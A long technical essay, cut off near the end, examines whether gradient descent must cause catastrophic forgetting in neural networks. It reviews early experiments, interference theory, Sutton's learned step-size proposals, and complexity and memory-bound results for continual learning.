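# Can gradient descent avoid catastrophic forgetting? The arguments and the evidence

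## What forgetting is and what "in principle" asks

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to quickly lose much of what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new. A network that has learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and then trains only on twos and threes, may soon fail at zeros and ones. McCloskey and Cohen gave the effect its name after a 1989 experiment in which a small network lost the addition facts it had learned. They chose "catastrophic" because people forget far less in comparable conditions, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Companies that want to add new data to a network often retrain it from scratch on all the data, which is expensive, because training on the new data alone does not work.

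Sources disagree about whether this has to happen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a piece of journalism, describes forgetting as just as inevitable in modern large language models as in the toy networks of the 1980s. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that interference between old and new learning may not be fundamental, and that it shrinks as models grow and as they start from broader prior training. It points out that developers train language models in several stages on very different kinds of data, which it argues could not work if each stage wiped out the one before.

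### Training on one task, then another

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters (or weights). Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on some data fall from the right answers; the squared difference between the two is a common choice. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, again and again:

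new w = w − h × (gradient of the loss at w)

Here w stands for all the parameters together and h for the step size, or learning rate. In practice each step uses a small random sample of the data, a variant called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Random samples are good enough when every example comes independently from one fixed distribution, an assumption called "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Under that assumption, the gradient on a sample equals, on average, the gradient on all the data, so a step that helps with the current sample tends to help with earlier ones too. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* that ordinary training makes this assumption. Real data often violate it. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient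 Descent for Neural Networks*, give the examples of new diseases, shifting markets and robots in unfamiliar surroundings.

Suppose a network trains on task A until it does well, and after that sees only task B. A task is a dataset or distribution that supplies the training examples for a while. Plain gradient descent means gradient descent on the loss of the current data only, with no stored examples from A and nothing to protect what the network learned from them. Performance on A usually falls, often steeply. If the same network trains on A and B mixed together, it learns both, so van de Ven and colleagues conclude that a shortage of capacity does not explain the forgetting. The severity was not obvious beforehand. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small parameter changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones.

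### Measuring the loss

The most common measure of forgetting is the drop in accuracy on old tasks. *CLEVA-Compass* (2021), a proposal for making experiments in this field comparable, gives the formula that Chaudhry and colleagues introduced in 2018. It subtracts the network's current accuracy on each old task from its best accuracy on that task, then averages the differences. A similar measure uses the accuracy right after training on the task instead of the best accuracy. If accuracy on a task is 80% right after training, rises to 85% and then falls to 70%, the first measure gives 15 points of forgetting and the second gives 10. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) still reports both.

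Measured by the raw drop in accuracy, weak models seem to forget less because they have less to lose. A network that falls from 90% to 60% loses 30 points and one that falls from 60% to 40% loses 20, but each loses a third of its accuracy. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) introduced a relative drop in *The Importance of Being Lazy* to compare networks of very different strength.

Theorists prefer to measure forgetting by loss rather than accuracy. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, define it as the average loss on all the tasks seen. In their setting, the model fits each task perfectly when it trains on it, so any loss comes from forgetting. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, use the rise in expected loss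 on a past task, which includes loss on examples the network never trained on.

Any of these numbers can mislead when read alone. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) warns that a method that hardly lets the network learn anything new will score very well on forgetting but end with poor accuracy. A low score on A also does not necessarily mean that the network has lost A for good. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) trained small networks on two classes of images, then on two others, then on the first two again. They recorded both the accuracy that survived and how much faster the network relearned the old classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the optimiser RMSProp kept the most accuracy, while ordinary SGD relearned fastest. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy on the old classes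 fell below 0.1% with all four optimisers, but relearning speed still differed between them. The choice of measure can therefore reverse a ranking, and an accuracy near zero does not show how much of the old solution remains in the parameters.

### The argument that forgetting is inherent

The case against gradient descent needs only a few steps. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) has it in brief; at full length it runs:

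1. At every step the learner computes the gradient from the current data, and these all come from task B.
2. That gradient has no term for task A. Two parameter settings that do equally well on B count as equally good, even if one of them ruins A.
3. Both tasks use the same parameters, so a change for the sake of B can alter the outputs on A.
4. So nothing in the procedure protects the solution to A.

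For plain gradient descent, all four steps are correct, and they show that nothing protects the old solution. People often draw the stronger conclusion that training on B must destroy it, which also requires that the changes needed to learn B harm A. Van de Ven and colleagues write only that training on a new task "likely" pushes the parameters away from their old optimum.

A model with two weights can learn a second task without forgetting the first, even when nothing protects what it learned. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has one example, the input (1, 0) with the right answer 1, and task B has one example, the input (0, 1) with the right answer 2. If both weights start at zero, training on A brings them to (1, 0). Training on B then changes only w₂, which brings the weights to (1, 2). The output on A's example is still exactly 1.

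Ibias (2025), in *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, makes what is probably the strongest opposing argument. The paper claims to prove that any weight-based method that minimises a loss will forget catastrophically when it moves to a different problem. The key step is that two settings of the weights can give the same outputs on the old task's data only if the settings are identical. This is false in the two-weight model, where (1, 0) and (1, 2) both give the output 1 on A's example, and for any network with more parameters than its data determine. Ibias also counts every change in the old outputs as catastrophic forgetting, even if the change is small or an improvement. The observation that shared weights create the danger still stands. Ibias exempts a lookup table, which adds a new entry for each new input, and a collection of networks with one task each.

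Taheri and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent on a small neural network can make forgetting arbitrarily small without any added method to prevent it. So the claim that gradient descent must forget is false in general, and the remaining questions are when forgetting happens and how severe it is.

### When a step on B hurts A

For a single small step there is a simple rule, which *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives from a Taylor expansion. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two losses at the current parameters. A step on B changes the parameters by −h × g_B. To first order, the loss on A changes by g_A times that movement:

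change in the loss on A ≈ −h × (g_A · g_B)

The dot is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. If g_A = (1, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1), the inner product is −1, so a step of size 0.1 on B raises the loss on A by about 0.1. If g_B were (0, 1), perpendicular to g_A, the loss on A would stay the same. Riemer and colleagues call it transfer when the inner product is positive, because learning one example improves the other, and interference when it is negative. The inner product is symmetric, so if B interferes with A at some setting of the parameters, A interferes with B there too. Examples that use entirely separate parameters always have gradients with an inner product of zero, so they can neither interfere with nor help each other.

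When training on A has converged, g_A is close to zero, so the rule predicts almost no harm from the first step on B, whatever B is. The harm comes from the curvature of A's loss. Suppose this loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² and the weights are at its minimum, w₁ = 1. A step of 0.1 with g_B = (−1, 1) moves w₁ to 1.1 and raises the loss on A to 0.005. The next such step raises it to 0.02, a larger increase, because g_A is no longer zero and now points against g_B. If B needed only w₂, the loss on A would not rise at either step.

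Zheng and colleagues extend the rule from one step to a whole course of training. They prove that the expected rise in an old task's training loss is at most minus the sum of all the terms h × (g_A · g_B), plus a remainder. At a constant step size, this remainder grows with the square of h and with the number of later steps. The proof assumes only that the loss is reasonably smooth and that its slope is bounded. Because the result is an upper limit, a positive sum that is large relative to the remainder guarantees little forgetting, but a negative sum does not prove that forgetting occurs. They also measured the sum while a network learned the hundred image classes of CIFAR-100 ten at a time. At a constant step size the sum was large and positive, which by the first-order rule alone would mean that old tasks had improved. The sum followed the measured change at all closely only when the step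 size kept shrinking from one task to the next. The remainder is therefore too big to ignore at ordinary step sizes.

### Three separate questions

"Can gradient descent avoid forgetting in principle?" runs together several questions, and they can have different answers for the same pair of tasks.

A task's solution set is the set of parameter settings that do well enough on it, and a joint solution is a setting that lies in the solution sets of all the tasks so far. Sometimes no joint solution exists. For example, if the same input has the right answer 0 in task A and 1 in task B, the best single answer is 0.5, which gives a squared loss of 0.25 on each task. No algorithm can get a lower average loss, however much it remembers. But if mixed training on A and B succeeds, a joint solution exists. Mixed training does succeed in the standard demonstrations of catastrophic forgetting, so the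 forgetting there is not caused by the lack of a joint solution.

A learner that keeps only its weights may not have enough information to recognise a joint solution. For example, the two-weight model from earlier might have weights (1, 0) when task A ends. Task A could have been "input (1, 0), answer 1" or "input (0, 1), answer 0", since these weights fit both. Task B then has the input (1, 1) and the answer 2. The joint solution is (1, 1) in the first case and (2, 0) in the second, and the learner cannot tell from its weights which case it is in. This is a limit on memory, so it applies to any method of updating the weights, including gradient descent.

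Does gradient descent reach the joint solution? In this example it does not. B's gradient pushes both weights up equally, so training stops at (1.5, 0.5), which fits B but misses A by 0.5 in either case. Keeping a record of A would not help, because plain gradient descent would not use it. In the earlier example, where A and B had the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same procedure reached the joint solution without any record of A. Of the three questions, only this one is about gradient descent itself, and the numbered argument above bears mainly on it.

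### Spare parameters, lazy and rich training, task labels

A model is overparameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its data, so many settings of those parameters fit equally well. In the linear models that Evron and colleagues study, each task has infinitely many perfect fits. With two weights and one training example, for instance, the perfect fits form a line. Larger solution sets leave more room for overlap between tasks, which is the main reason to hope that plain gradient descent might find a joint solution. But they don't guarantee an overlap, so Evron and colleagues have to assume that a joint solution exists. They consider this reasonable for very large models, but it fails at any size when the same input has two contradictory answers.

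In lazy training, a network's internal features, the activations of its hidden units, hardly change from their random starting values. The network then behaves like a linear model, in that its output changes in proportion to the change in its parameters. This makes forgetting much easier to analyse, because theorems about linear models apply and how strongly a change made for one input affects the output on another is fixed from the start.

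In rich training, also called feature learning, the internal features change substantially. How much training on B disturbs A then changes as training goes on, and results about linear models are no longer enough to determine it. Graldi and colleagues treat lazy and rich training as two ends of a scale and move along it by adjusting a single number in the network's set-up. When they trained the network on all the data of an image benchmark at once, more feature learning gave lower error. Lazy training therefore has a drawback, even if it turns out to help with forgetting.

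A task label identifies, at test time, which task an input belongs to. It makes the problem far easier, sometimes trivial. With a label, the learner can keep a separate network for each task and pick the right one, so there is no forgetting. The label also removes the contradiction in the example with answers 0 and 1, since the two cases no longer have the same input. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) illustrates how much the label matters by splitting the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In task-incremental learning, the network gets the label and only has to choose between two digits. In domain-incremental learning, it gets no label, but the question stays the same throughout, for instance whether the digit is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, it must identify the digit out of all ten without a label, so it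 has to distinguish digits that never appeared together in training.

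## The 1989 addition experiment and the argument drawn from it

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen wanted to know whether neural networks could model human memory. Researchers at the time usually trained a network on all its examples mixed together. But people learn arithmetic and most other things in sequence, so McCloskey and Cohen trained their network that way too.

### Ones, then twos

McCloskey and Cohen's network was trained to add two digits. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), who rebuilt it, describe its layout in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, each connected to every unit in the next layer. Twelve input units represented the first digit, twelve the second and four the operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, so consecutive digits shared two of them. The output gave the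 tens and ones digits of the answer in the same code. McCloskey and Cohen trained the network by backpropagation, which computes the gradient for a multilayer network by passing the output errors back through its layers.

McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 1 + 9 and 2 + 1 to 9 + 1) until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes. They then trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts (2 + 1 to 2 + 9 and 1 + 2 to 9 + 2). Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after two. Robert French's review of the field's first decade, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), reports that it fell to 20% within five passes and 1% after five more, with no correct answers by the fifteenth. Hetherington and Seidenberg's replication, averaged over five runs, gave similar results,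 about 54% after one pass and 18% after five.

When the problems came in random order from the whole addition table, the same network learned all of them, so a joint solution existed.

McCloskey and Cohen compared a network's forgetting with people's, using a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood. Its subjects learned a list of nonsense syllables paired with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. They forgot the first list fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the same task, with an extra input pattern to mark which list it was on. After the amount of second-list training at which people could still recall 50% of the first list, the network could recall almost none of it. Its answers for the first list tended to resemble the adjectives from the second.

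In 1990, Roger Ratcliff extended the finding to recognition memory, the ability to tell whether one has met an item before. He tested backpropagation networks of several sizes and types, and they lost much of what they had learned well after even one training trial on new material. They retained items learned in a group better than items learned singly, but the losses were still large. The networks also became worse at telling old items from new ones as they learned more, whereas people become better. In these networks, an item counts as familiar if the network can reproduce it at the output. Sharkey and Sharkey later suggested that the decline can happen because a network that has learned enough items may learn to copy any input, which makes every item count as familiar.

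McCloskey and Cohen tried to reduce the interference by changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, training longer on the first list, freezing some of the connections, and using targets of 0 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. None of these changes reduced it enough. Ratcliff found that extra hidden units did not help either, and Hetherington and Seidenberg got similar results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units. Longer training failed because it brings the old items closer to their targets but adds nothing about them to the gradient of the new ones. The tests on hidden units cover a very narrow range by modern standards, and they do not settle what happens in a network with thousands of units per layer.

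McCloskey and Cohen concluded that some interference must occur whenever new learning changes weights that represent old learning, and that it grows with the amount of new learning. In backpropagation networks, it becomes catastrophic when the learning is sequential. French's review describes the resulting worry that the single set of shared weights might limit these networks, much as Minsky and Papert had proved limits twenty years earlier on the perceptron, an early and simpler kind of network.

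The experiments support the claim about sequential learning, at least for small networks. The claim that changing shared weights must cause interference is too strong, and the earlier model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ provides a counterexample. If task A is the input (1, 1) with the answer 1, training from zero ends at the weights (0.5, 0.5). If task B is the input (1, −1) with the answer 1, training on B then moves the weights to (1, 0). Both weights that A relies on have changed, but the output on A is still exactly 1.

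### Overlap between hidden representations

In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991), French argued that shared weights were so harmful in practice because different items have overlapping hidden representations. An item's hidden representation is the pattern of activity it produces across the hidden units.

The mechanism is easiest to see in the last layer of weights. When the network learns a new item, the weight from a hidden unit to an output unit changes by an amount proportional to

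(error at the output unit) × (activity of the hidden unit)

For an old item, this shifts the total input to the same output unit in proportion to

(error on the new item) × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)

where the a's are the hidden activities for the new item and the b's are those for the old one. If no hidden unit is active for both items, the sum is zero and the change does the old item no harm. If many units are active for both, and the error is large, the old answer moves a long way. French's workshop report, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, accordingly describes forgetting as worst when high overlap meets a large output error. The addition facts have plenty of overlap from the start. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 share five of their six active digit units, yet the answers differ.

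French measured the overlap between two activity patterns by taking the smaller activity at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) this gives 0.3. A lookup table has no overlap and never forgets, but it cannot generalise to inputs it has not stored. French wanted something in between, with each item using a few hidden units instead of all of them.

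His method, activation sharpening, adds a step to ordinary training. After an input reaches the hidden layer, the method raises the activity of each of the few most active units by a fifth of its distance from 1 and lowers all the other activities by a fifth. For example, an activity of 0.6 in one of the most active units becomes 0.68, and an activity of 0.3 in one of the others becomes 0.24. The method treats the differences between the old and new activities as errors and adjusts the weights into the hidden layer to reduce them. An ordinary backpropagation step follows.

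French tested sharpening on a network with eight units in each layer. The network learned eleven associations, then one new one, and he tested it on one of the original eleven. It recalled the old association very poorly at first, so he counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn it. Ordinary backpropagation took 330 cycles on average over twenty runs. Sharpening one unit cut this to 81, and sharpening two cut it to 53. Sharpening three took 175 cycles, and with four or five the benefit disappeared. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives every item a distinct pattern. With eight hidden units, one active unit allows only 8 patterns, too few for the eleven associations, and two allow 28, so the rule picks two, the number that gave the fastest relearning. These relearning times show that the old solution was easier to recover, but not that it had survived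 intact.

Sharpening failed on large data sets because the number of patterns with only a few active units is limited. French also expected it to reduce the network's ability to generalise, and thought this trade-off inevitable. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky disagreed with him at the workshop. He reported simulations in which methods such as sharpening reduced interference without hurting generalisation, and found a loss only in models that narrowed the range of inputs to which each hidden unit responds. Later methods that give tasks separate or sparse parameters build on French's idea.

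If overlap causes the forgetting, the problem is how the network distributes its knowledge, and gradient descent will preserve old items whenever their representations are separate enough. The best early evidence for this comes from McRae and Hetherington (1993), who kept the learning rule the same and changed only the starting weights. They first trained a network on a large random sample of items from a regular domain, such as English words, and then gave it new items in sequence. Interference almost vanished because the early training had led the network to encode new items with less overlap. However, the network had already learned the regularities of the domain from mixed data, so the result is weak evidence about sequences of unrelated tasks.

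Others still blamed the learning rule. Chris Kortge argued in 1990 that backpropagation changes weights that had little to do with the error, and he proposed a rule that concentrates the change on the novel parts of an input. According to French's review, Kortge's rule worked by reducing overlap. The two explanations are related, because the learning rule affects how much representations overlap. In French's small network, ordinary backpropagation spread activity roughly evenly over the hidden units. The loss on the current data does not reward separate representations, so gradient descent produces them only when the data or the starting weights favour them.

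### Relearning what the network had forgotten

Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that the network had really forgotten the ones. They trained their copy of it on the ones for 40 passes, then on the twos for 40, and then on a mixture of the ones and a new set, the threes. If training on the twos had completely erased the ones, the network should have learned the ones and the threes at the same speed. It relearned the ones faster over the first 25 passes, a clear difference across ten runs. The two sets were equally hard for a control network that learned both from scratch. Psychologists call such a head start "savings", after a measure that Ebbinghaus used in 1885 to study his own memory.

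In their paper, accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes of retraining and to 97.5% in five. Much of this quick recovery must have come from general skill at addition, because over the same five passes the network did about equally well on the threes, which it had never seen. The savings specific to the ones are in the slower part of the curve, after the fifth pass.

Hetherington and Seidenberg then changed the training schedule. McCloskey and Cohen had trained in strict blocks, with no ones once the twos began, whereas children's arithmetic exercises mix old problems with new. In the new schedule, each set came in gradually while earlier sets faded out, through five stages of ten passes each. The ones did not appear in the last stage. The network then continued training without them, and after 35 passes and 2,730 problems from other sets it still got 91% of the ones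 right. The method was still gradient descent, but on a different sequence of data, with some old examples mixed in for a while. The collapse therefore depended heavily on the strict blocks, but the experiment leaves open whether plain gradient descent can learn from strict blocks without catastrophic forgetting.

Later work showed that forgetting is not always this shallow, according to French's review, and researchers came to report savings and accuracy together. The relearning tests by Ashley and colleagues continue that practice. More recent research has also looked inside networks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes findings that interference is strongest in the output layers, while earlier layers keep information about old tasks that retraining the output layer can recover. Some of what language models appear to lose in fine-tuning is also hidden rather than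 erased. Savings matter to the argument about gradient descent because they mean that the drop in accuracy overstates how far the weights have moved from a good solution. They are less useful to someone who needs the network to answer correctly now and has no old data to retrain it on.

### Sutton's argument, from 1986 to 2026

Richard Sutton had already blamed gradient descent for forgetting in *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks* (1986), three years before the addition experiment. Gradient descent makes its largest changes to the weights with the largest derivatives, which tend to belong to units the network already relies on. In Sutton's example, an output unit receives signals from three hidden units through weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Other things being equal, changing the third unit's incoming weights affects performance 100 times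 as much as changing the first unit's. When new patterns arrive, gradient descent therefore rebuilds the most useful unit and hardly changes the least useful one, which is the opposite of what a learner should do.

Sutton made a broader claim in September 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that gradient descent "will not make you generalize well". He defined generalisation as the effect, good or bad, that training on one situation has on behaviour in others. Catastrophic interference is then a case of bad generalisation. He said that when many solutions fit the data but only some generalise well, nothing in the algorithm favours the ones that do. When networks do generalise well, he credits the researchers, who try different designs until one works.

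In 2026 Sutton appeared on the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast with Khurram Javed, his former student, with whom he co-founded the company Oak Lab. In the episode, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed said that updating a whole model on a single new example badly damages what it already knew. He said companies get around this by collecting data from many users and training on it in large batches, which doesn't help a person who wants to teach something to their own copy. Sutton called the problem "totally curable" with the right algorithm.

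His solution has two parts. The first is to give every weight its own step size, which the system learns along with everything else. Most of the step sizes become tiny, so a new example changes only the few weights that should change. The second is to keep trying new units without waiting for gradient descent to produce them. His example was continual backpropagation, which he and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. It is ordinary backpropagation except that, throughout training, it resets a small number of little-used units to fresh random weights. Backpropagation then tests whether each new unit is worth keeping. In ordinary training, the weights are random only at the start, and their variety gradually declines.

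The *Nature* paper found that networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually become worse at learning new ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it is a different problem from forgetting, since a network can have either one without the other. *The Plasticity Crisis in Continual Deep Learning*, an essay on the paper, warns that confusing the two leads researchers to apply the wrong remedy. Common techniques such as weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, can reduce loss of plasticity considerably.

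Continual backpropagation does little by itself to protect old knowledge. It provides fresh units for new learning, which may reduce how much the old ones change. But a unit that only the old task needs can look idle while the network trains on the new task, and the algorithm may then reset it. Sequoia's summary of the episode credits the ideas behind continual backpropagation with solving catastrophic forgetting, but Sutton's own explanation is that the learned step sizes protect old knowledge.

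The 2025 and 2026 statements do not conflict. In 2025 he was talking about gradient descent as people now use it, and he said in the same interview that the field needs algorithms that make generalisation good. A month earlier he had given a talk, which the Alberta research institute Amii published as *The OaK Architecture* (2025), describing a design in which every weight has its own learned step size. He had already suggested individual learning rates, and a process of generating and testing new features, in his 1986 paper. Learned step sizes still use the gradient, and in the 1986 paper he proposed setting them by gradient descent at a second level, but generating new units does not use the gradient.

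Separate step sizes could prevent forgetting in the earlier two-weight example, where the weights (1, 0) did not show whether task A had used the first input or the second. Suppose the weight A used has a step size near zero when training begins on B, the input (1, 1) with the answer 2. If A used w₁, only w₂ moves, and training ends at (1, 1). If A used w₂, only w₁ moves, and training ends at (2, 0). In each case the result is the joint solution. The step sizes store information about A that the weights do not, so this method adds a form of memory as well as changing the learning rule.

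Giving each weight its own step size fails when a task depends on a combination of weights. Let task A be the input (1, 1) with the answer 1, which leaves the weights at (0.5, 0.5), and let task B be the input (1, 0) with the answer 1. The joint solution is (1, 0), so w₂ has to fall. B's gradient for w₂ is always zero, so no choice of step sizes can lower it while the network trains on B. Sutton recognized this limit in 1986. He wrote that individual rates suit a loss whose steep and shallow directions line up with single weights, but that the general case needs a full matrix of factors linking every weight to every other, which he considered impractical. A network that learns its own features might arrange them so that single weights matter separately, but neither Sutton nor Javed gave evidence of this in the podcast.

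Javed does not think the method would work on an existing language model. He said the system has to learn its step sizes together with its knowledge, so someone would have to train a new model from scratch. Sutton said they hope to combine the two parts well "in the next couple years".

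## Theorems that bind every learner: limits of computation and memory

Sutton's remedy for forgetting is a better learning rule, but some limits hold for every learning rule because their proofs don't restrict how the learner updates its weights. These limits concern how hard it is to find a joint solution and how much a learner has to remember to find it.

### A point in every solution set

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, model a learner as two functions applied after each task. One computes the new parameters and the other computes the new stored information, both from the old parameters, the old stored information and the current task's data. The stored information can be anything, from a handful of old examples to a copy of the network for every past task. Plain gradient descent is the special case that stores nothing.

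In this framework, a task's solution set contains the parameter settings that pass some yes-or-no test, such as having an average loss of at most 0.01. A learner avoids catastrophic forgetting if, after each task, its parameters pass the test on every task so far. The parameters must therefore lie in the intersection of the solution sets so far, which can only shrink as tasks arrive.

Suppose a learner has finished nine tasks and now faces a tenth. Let A be the intersection of the first nine solution sets and B the solution set of the tenth task. To learn the tenth task without forgetting the others, the learner must find a parameter setting that lies in both A and B. Anyone with a quick procedure for finding such a setting whenever one exists could also quickly decide whether one exists, by running the procedure and testing the result. Learning without forgetting is therefore at least as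 hard as deciding whether A and B intersect.

The paper's formal definition is stricter than this and requires the learner to succeed on every possible sequence of tasks. Taken literally, it assumes that the sets always intersect, so there is no need to decide whether they do. The argument still works for a learner that only has to succeed when a joint solution exists.

The difficulty of the decision depends on the shapes of the sets. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. An algorithm is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that learning without forgetting is NP-hard if the tasks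 can produce either every polytope (a bounded region with flat faces, such as a cube) or every tropical hypersurface as a solution set.

### The linear example

To show how little it takes, Knoblauch and colleagues use a linear model and count it as good enough on a task if every prediction is within some tolerance of the right answer. With two weights and a tolerance of 0.1, an example with the input (1, 1) and the answer 1 requires that

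0.9 ≤ w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1.1

For a linear model with two weights, the weights that fit one example within a fixed error form a strip in the plane, described by two inequalities. A task with n examples gives 2n inequalities, and the weights that satisfy them all form a flat-sided region called a polytope. Since suitable data can produce any polytope, Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that optimal continual learning is NP-hard even for linear models.

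That conclusion is wrong. Two such regions meet if some setting of the weights satisfies all their inequalities at once. Checking this is a linear programme, and mathematicians have known since 1979 that linear programmes can be solved in polynomial time. If a second task has the input (1, −1) and the answer 1, its strip is 0.9 ≤ w₁ − w₂ ≤ 1.1, and the two strips meet in a small square around (1, 0). If a third task has the input (1, 0) and the answer 2, it needs w₁ to be at least 1.9, but the first two tasks together keep w₁ at or below 1.1, so no joint solution exists. A standard solver can quickly determine whether a joint solution exists. The number of inequalities grows only in proportion to the data, so a hundred tasks with a thousand examples each give 200,000. The paper's other version of the test, which limits the average error instead of each error, also becomes a linear programme,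 with one extra variable per example.

The mistake is that the cited theorem concerns computing a full description of an intersection, not deciding whether it is empty. A polytope can be described by the inequalities for its faces or by a list of its corners. Tiwary (2008), in *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes*, proved that computing the corners or the faces of an intersection is NP-hard when one polytope is given by its corners and the other by its faces. Computing the corners is also NP-hard when both are given by their corners. The yes-or-no versions of these problems ask whether the intersection differs from a given candidate polytope. Deciding whether the intersection is empty is much easier. For two polytopes given by inequalities, as in the linear example, Tiwary notes that linear programming even yields the full list of faces. For two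 polytopes given by their corners, a linear programme can search for a weighted average of one set of corners that equals a weighted average of the other. So polytopes do not make the problem NP-hard in any of these representations, although Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, repeat the claim.

The result for tropical hypersurfaces still holds. A tropical hypersurface is the set of points where at least two of several linear functions tie for the smallest value. Theobald proved in *On the Frontiers of Polynomial Computations in Tropical Geometry* that deciding whether a collection of these surfaces has a common point is NP-hard if the collection can be of any size, though a polynomial-time algorithm exists if the number of surfaces is fixed in advance. The hardness proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions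 such as "p or q or not r". Some surfaces force each coordinate to be 0 or 1, and the others exclude the points that break one of the conditions.

The same idea gives a learning problem. Suppose a model's output is a product of up to three factors, such as (w₁ − 1) × (w₂ − 1) × w₃, where the input specifies the factors and the right answer is always 0. A task with the output w₁ × (w₁ − 1) forces w₁ to be 0 or 1. The three-factor product in the example is zero only if w₁ is 1, w₂ is 1 or w₃ is 0, which is a 3-SAT condition. Each task is easy to solve by itself, but finding weights that solve all of them means solving 3-SAT. Learning without forgetting is therefore NP-hard for some non-linear models when the number of tasks has no limit.

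However, this hardness has little to do with learning in sequence, because a learner given all the 3-SAT tasks at once faces exactly the same problem. When mixed training on old and new data succeeds, as it does in the standard demonstrations of forgetting, finding a joint solution was evidently not too hard. NP-hardness also describes the worst case, which may be rare in practice. In *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) remark that the success of deep networks has overturned learning theory's predictions of computational intractability.

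### Perfect memory

Knoblauch and colleagues' other result does not depend on the argument about polytopes. It concerns what a learner has to store, and it needs some definitions:

1. Two parameter settings are equivalent if every possible task's solution set contains either both of them or neither. No sequence of tasks can then separate them.
2. From each class of equivalent settings, pick one representative.
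3. A learner has perfect memory if, after any number of tasks, one can compute a certain set from its parameters and stored information alone. This set must include the representative of every class that solves all the tasks so far, and it must not include any setting that fails one of them.

Perfect memory is therefore a record of which solutions are still open. It does not have to contain any of the old data.

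The published definition of equivalence contains a mistake. It counts setting a as equivalent to setting b if every solution set that contains b also contains a, but it doesn't require the reverse. If the only solution sets are {1} and {1, 2}, then 1 is equivalent to 2 but 2 is not equivalent to 1, which contradicts a lemma in the paper. The symmetric definition in step 1 fixes the proof.

The proof that a learner needs perfect memory shows how a learner without it can fail. Suppose the setting (1, 1) solves every task so far, but the stored information no longer shows that it is still open. Later tasks may then rule out every other setting, leaving a joint solution that the learner has lost track of. The main condition for this failure is that the possible tasks are varied enough for a finite number of them to single out any class. Linear models with exact fits meet this condition, because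 a single task can determine every weight. The theorem also assumes that the learner's reconstructed set never contains a setting that the tasks have ruled out and never readmits one that it has dropped.

In the first section's two-weight example, the weights (1, 0) fit two possible versions of task A. Any weights with w₁ = 1 solve one version, and any weights with w₂ = 0 solve the other. A learner that keeps only its weights cannot determine which version it was trained on, so it does not have perfect memory.

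The amount of storage this takes varies widely. With exact fits in a linear model, each example is one equation, and a model with n weights can have at most n independent equations, however many examples arrive. A model with two weights therefore needs at most two equations, but one with a million weights can need a million equations of a million numbers each, a million times the size of the model. If the test allows some tolerance, the set of weights that pass it can keep gaining faces as the number of examples grows.

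Knoblauch and colleagues use the theorem to explain why methods that replay old data tend to do better than methods that only penalise changes to the weights. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it, because a small store of old examples is also an imperfect memory, and the theorem does not measure how much a learner loses when its memory is imperfect.

### Memory that grows with the number of tasks

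Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the memory a learner needs. It is much larger than the bound they credit to Knoblauch and colleagues, which is only about the size of a single solution.

In this setting, a learner faces a series of tasks, each a distribution of examples with yes-or-no labels. It can draw any number of examples from the current task and has unlimited computation, but it carries only a fixed number of bits from one task to the next. After the last task, it must produce a function from those bits. It succeeds if, with 99% probability, the function's error rate is at most ε on every task. The learner knows in advance a class of functions that contains one with no errors on any task, so a joint solution exists.

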